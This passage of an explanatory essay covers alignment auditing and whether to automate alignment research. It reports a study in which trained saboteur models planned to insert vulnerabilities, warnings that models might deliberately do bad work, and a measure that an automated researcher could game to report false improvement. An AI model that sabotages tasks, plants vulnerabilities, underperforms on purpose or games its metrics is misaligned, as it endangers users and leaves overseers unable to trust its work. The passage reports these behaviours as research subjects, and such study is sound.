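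Models may also inherit traits from each other's output in ways that people can't see. The researchers made the saboteurs' training examples by instructing a model to sabotage its tasks, then deleted the instructions and the model's private reasoning. After training on such examples, one saboteur completed the words "The next time I'm deployed" with a plan to insert vulnerabilities. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this may be subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that doesn't mention it. If so, it resembles the hidden changes Thompson's compiler passed on. But some of the examples contained open sabotage, so the saboteur might have learned its goal from those.

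### The dispute over automating alignment research

Finding flaws in models is part of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some researchers want AI to do much of this work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* argues that safety research will otherwise fall behind as AI does more of the building of AI. The company had Claude train other models, without a person directing each step, to reduce common failures such as deceiving users or helping with dangerous requests.

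The scale of AuditBench shows the appeal of automated auditing. AuditBench runs each of 13 sets of tools 16 times on each of 56 models, for a total of 11,648 audits. If a person spent two hours on each audit, the time Bowman had for five models together with an agent's help, the work would take almost 12 years of full-time labor. That person would also remember the answers from earlier audits of the same models.

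The case against begins with what people can measure. Anthropic says it chose these failures partly because public benchmarks already exist for them, and contrasts them with problems that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. Google's training run shows how a measure can mislead even for a common failure. An automated researcher whose only goal was to reduce talk of hacking could have reported a 61 percent improvement.

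In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats evaluation as a central difficulty but is fairly hopeful. He distinguishes empirical research, in which experiments can show whether an idea works, from conceptual research, in which people have to judge arguments. He expects empirical research to be easier to automate safely and thinks it could then help people evaluate conceptual research. He also warns that models might deliberately do bad work and that companies might not allow enough time.

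The AI researcher Richard Ngo is skeptical of depending on measurable progress at all. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposed making auditing a field where researchers compete to raise scores. Ngo replied that great science comes from new ways of describing the world, which nobody can compare with the old ones by score. His objection was to scoring, but it also applies to automated researchers because they need some signal of success. Carlsmith's plan would have to overcome this objection at the conceptual stage. The objection has less force against auditing for known flaws, where a higher score means that the auditor finds more of them.

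Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue against fully automating science, even if AI does the research better than people. They write that an AI system's past accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will stay accurate in new areas or pursue people's goals. Confirming either requires an independent check, which they think for now needs people who understand the work. People must therefore keep the skills to challenge AI's findings and pass those skills on to new researchers. Otherwise alignment research would end up in a skill loop.

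They accept that understanding takes time, and that people may die waiting for a cure that AI could have found sooner. So they would let people use results that pass tests before anyone can explain them, as doctors did with general anesthesia for more than a century. Such results would enter the scientific record as verified but not yet understood, and explaining them would become a priority. Under that rule, Astra's repair of the small Qwen model could count as verified now, and as understood once researchers could explain why those 128,000 weights had caused the loops. If Goedecke is right about the steps Astra took, that may not take long.
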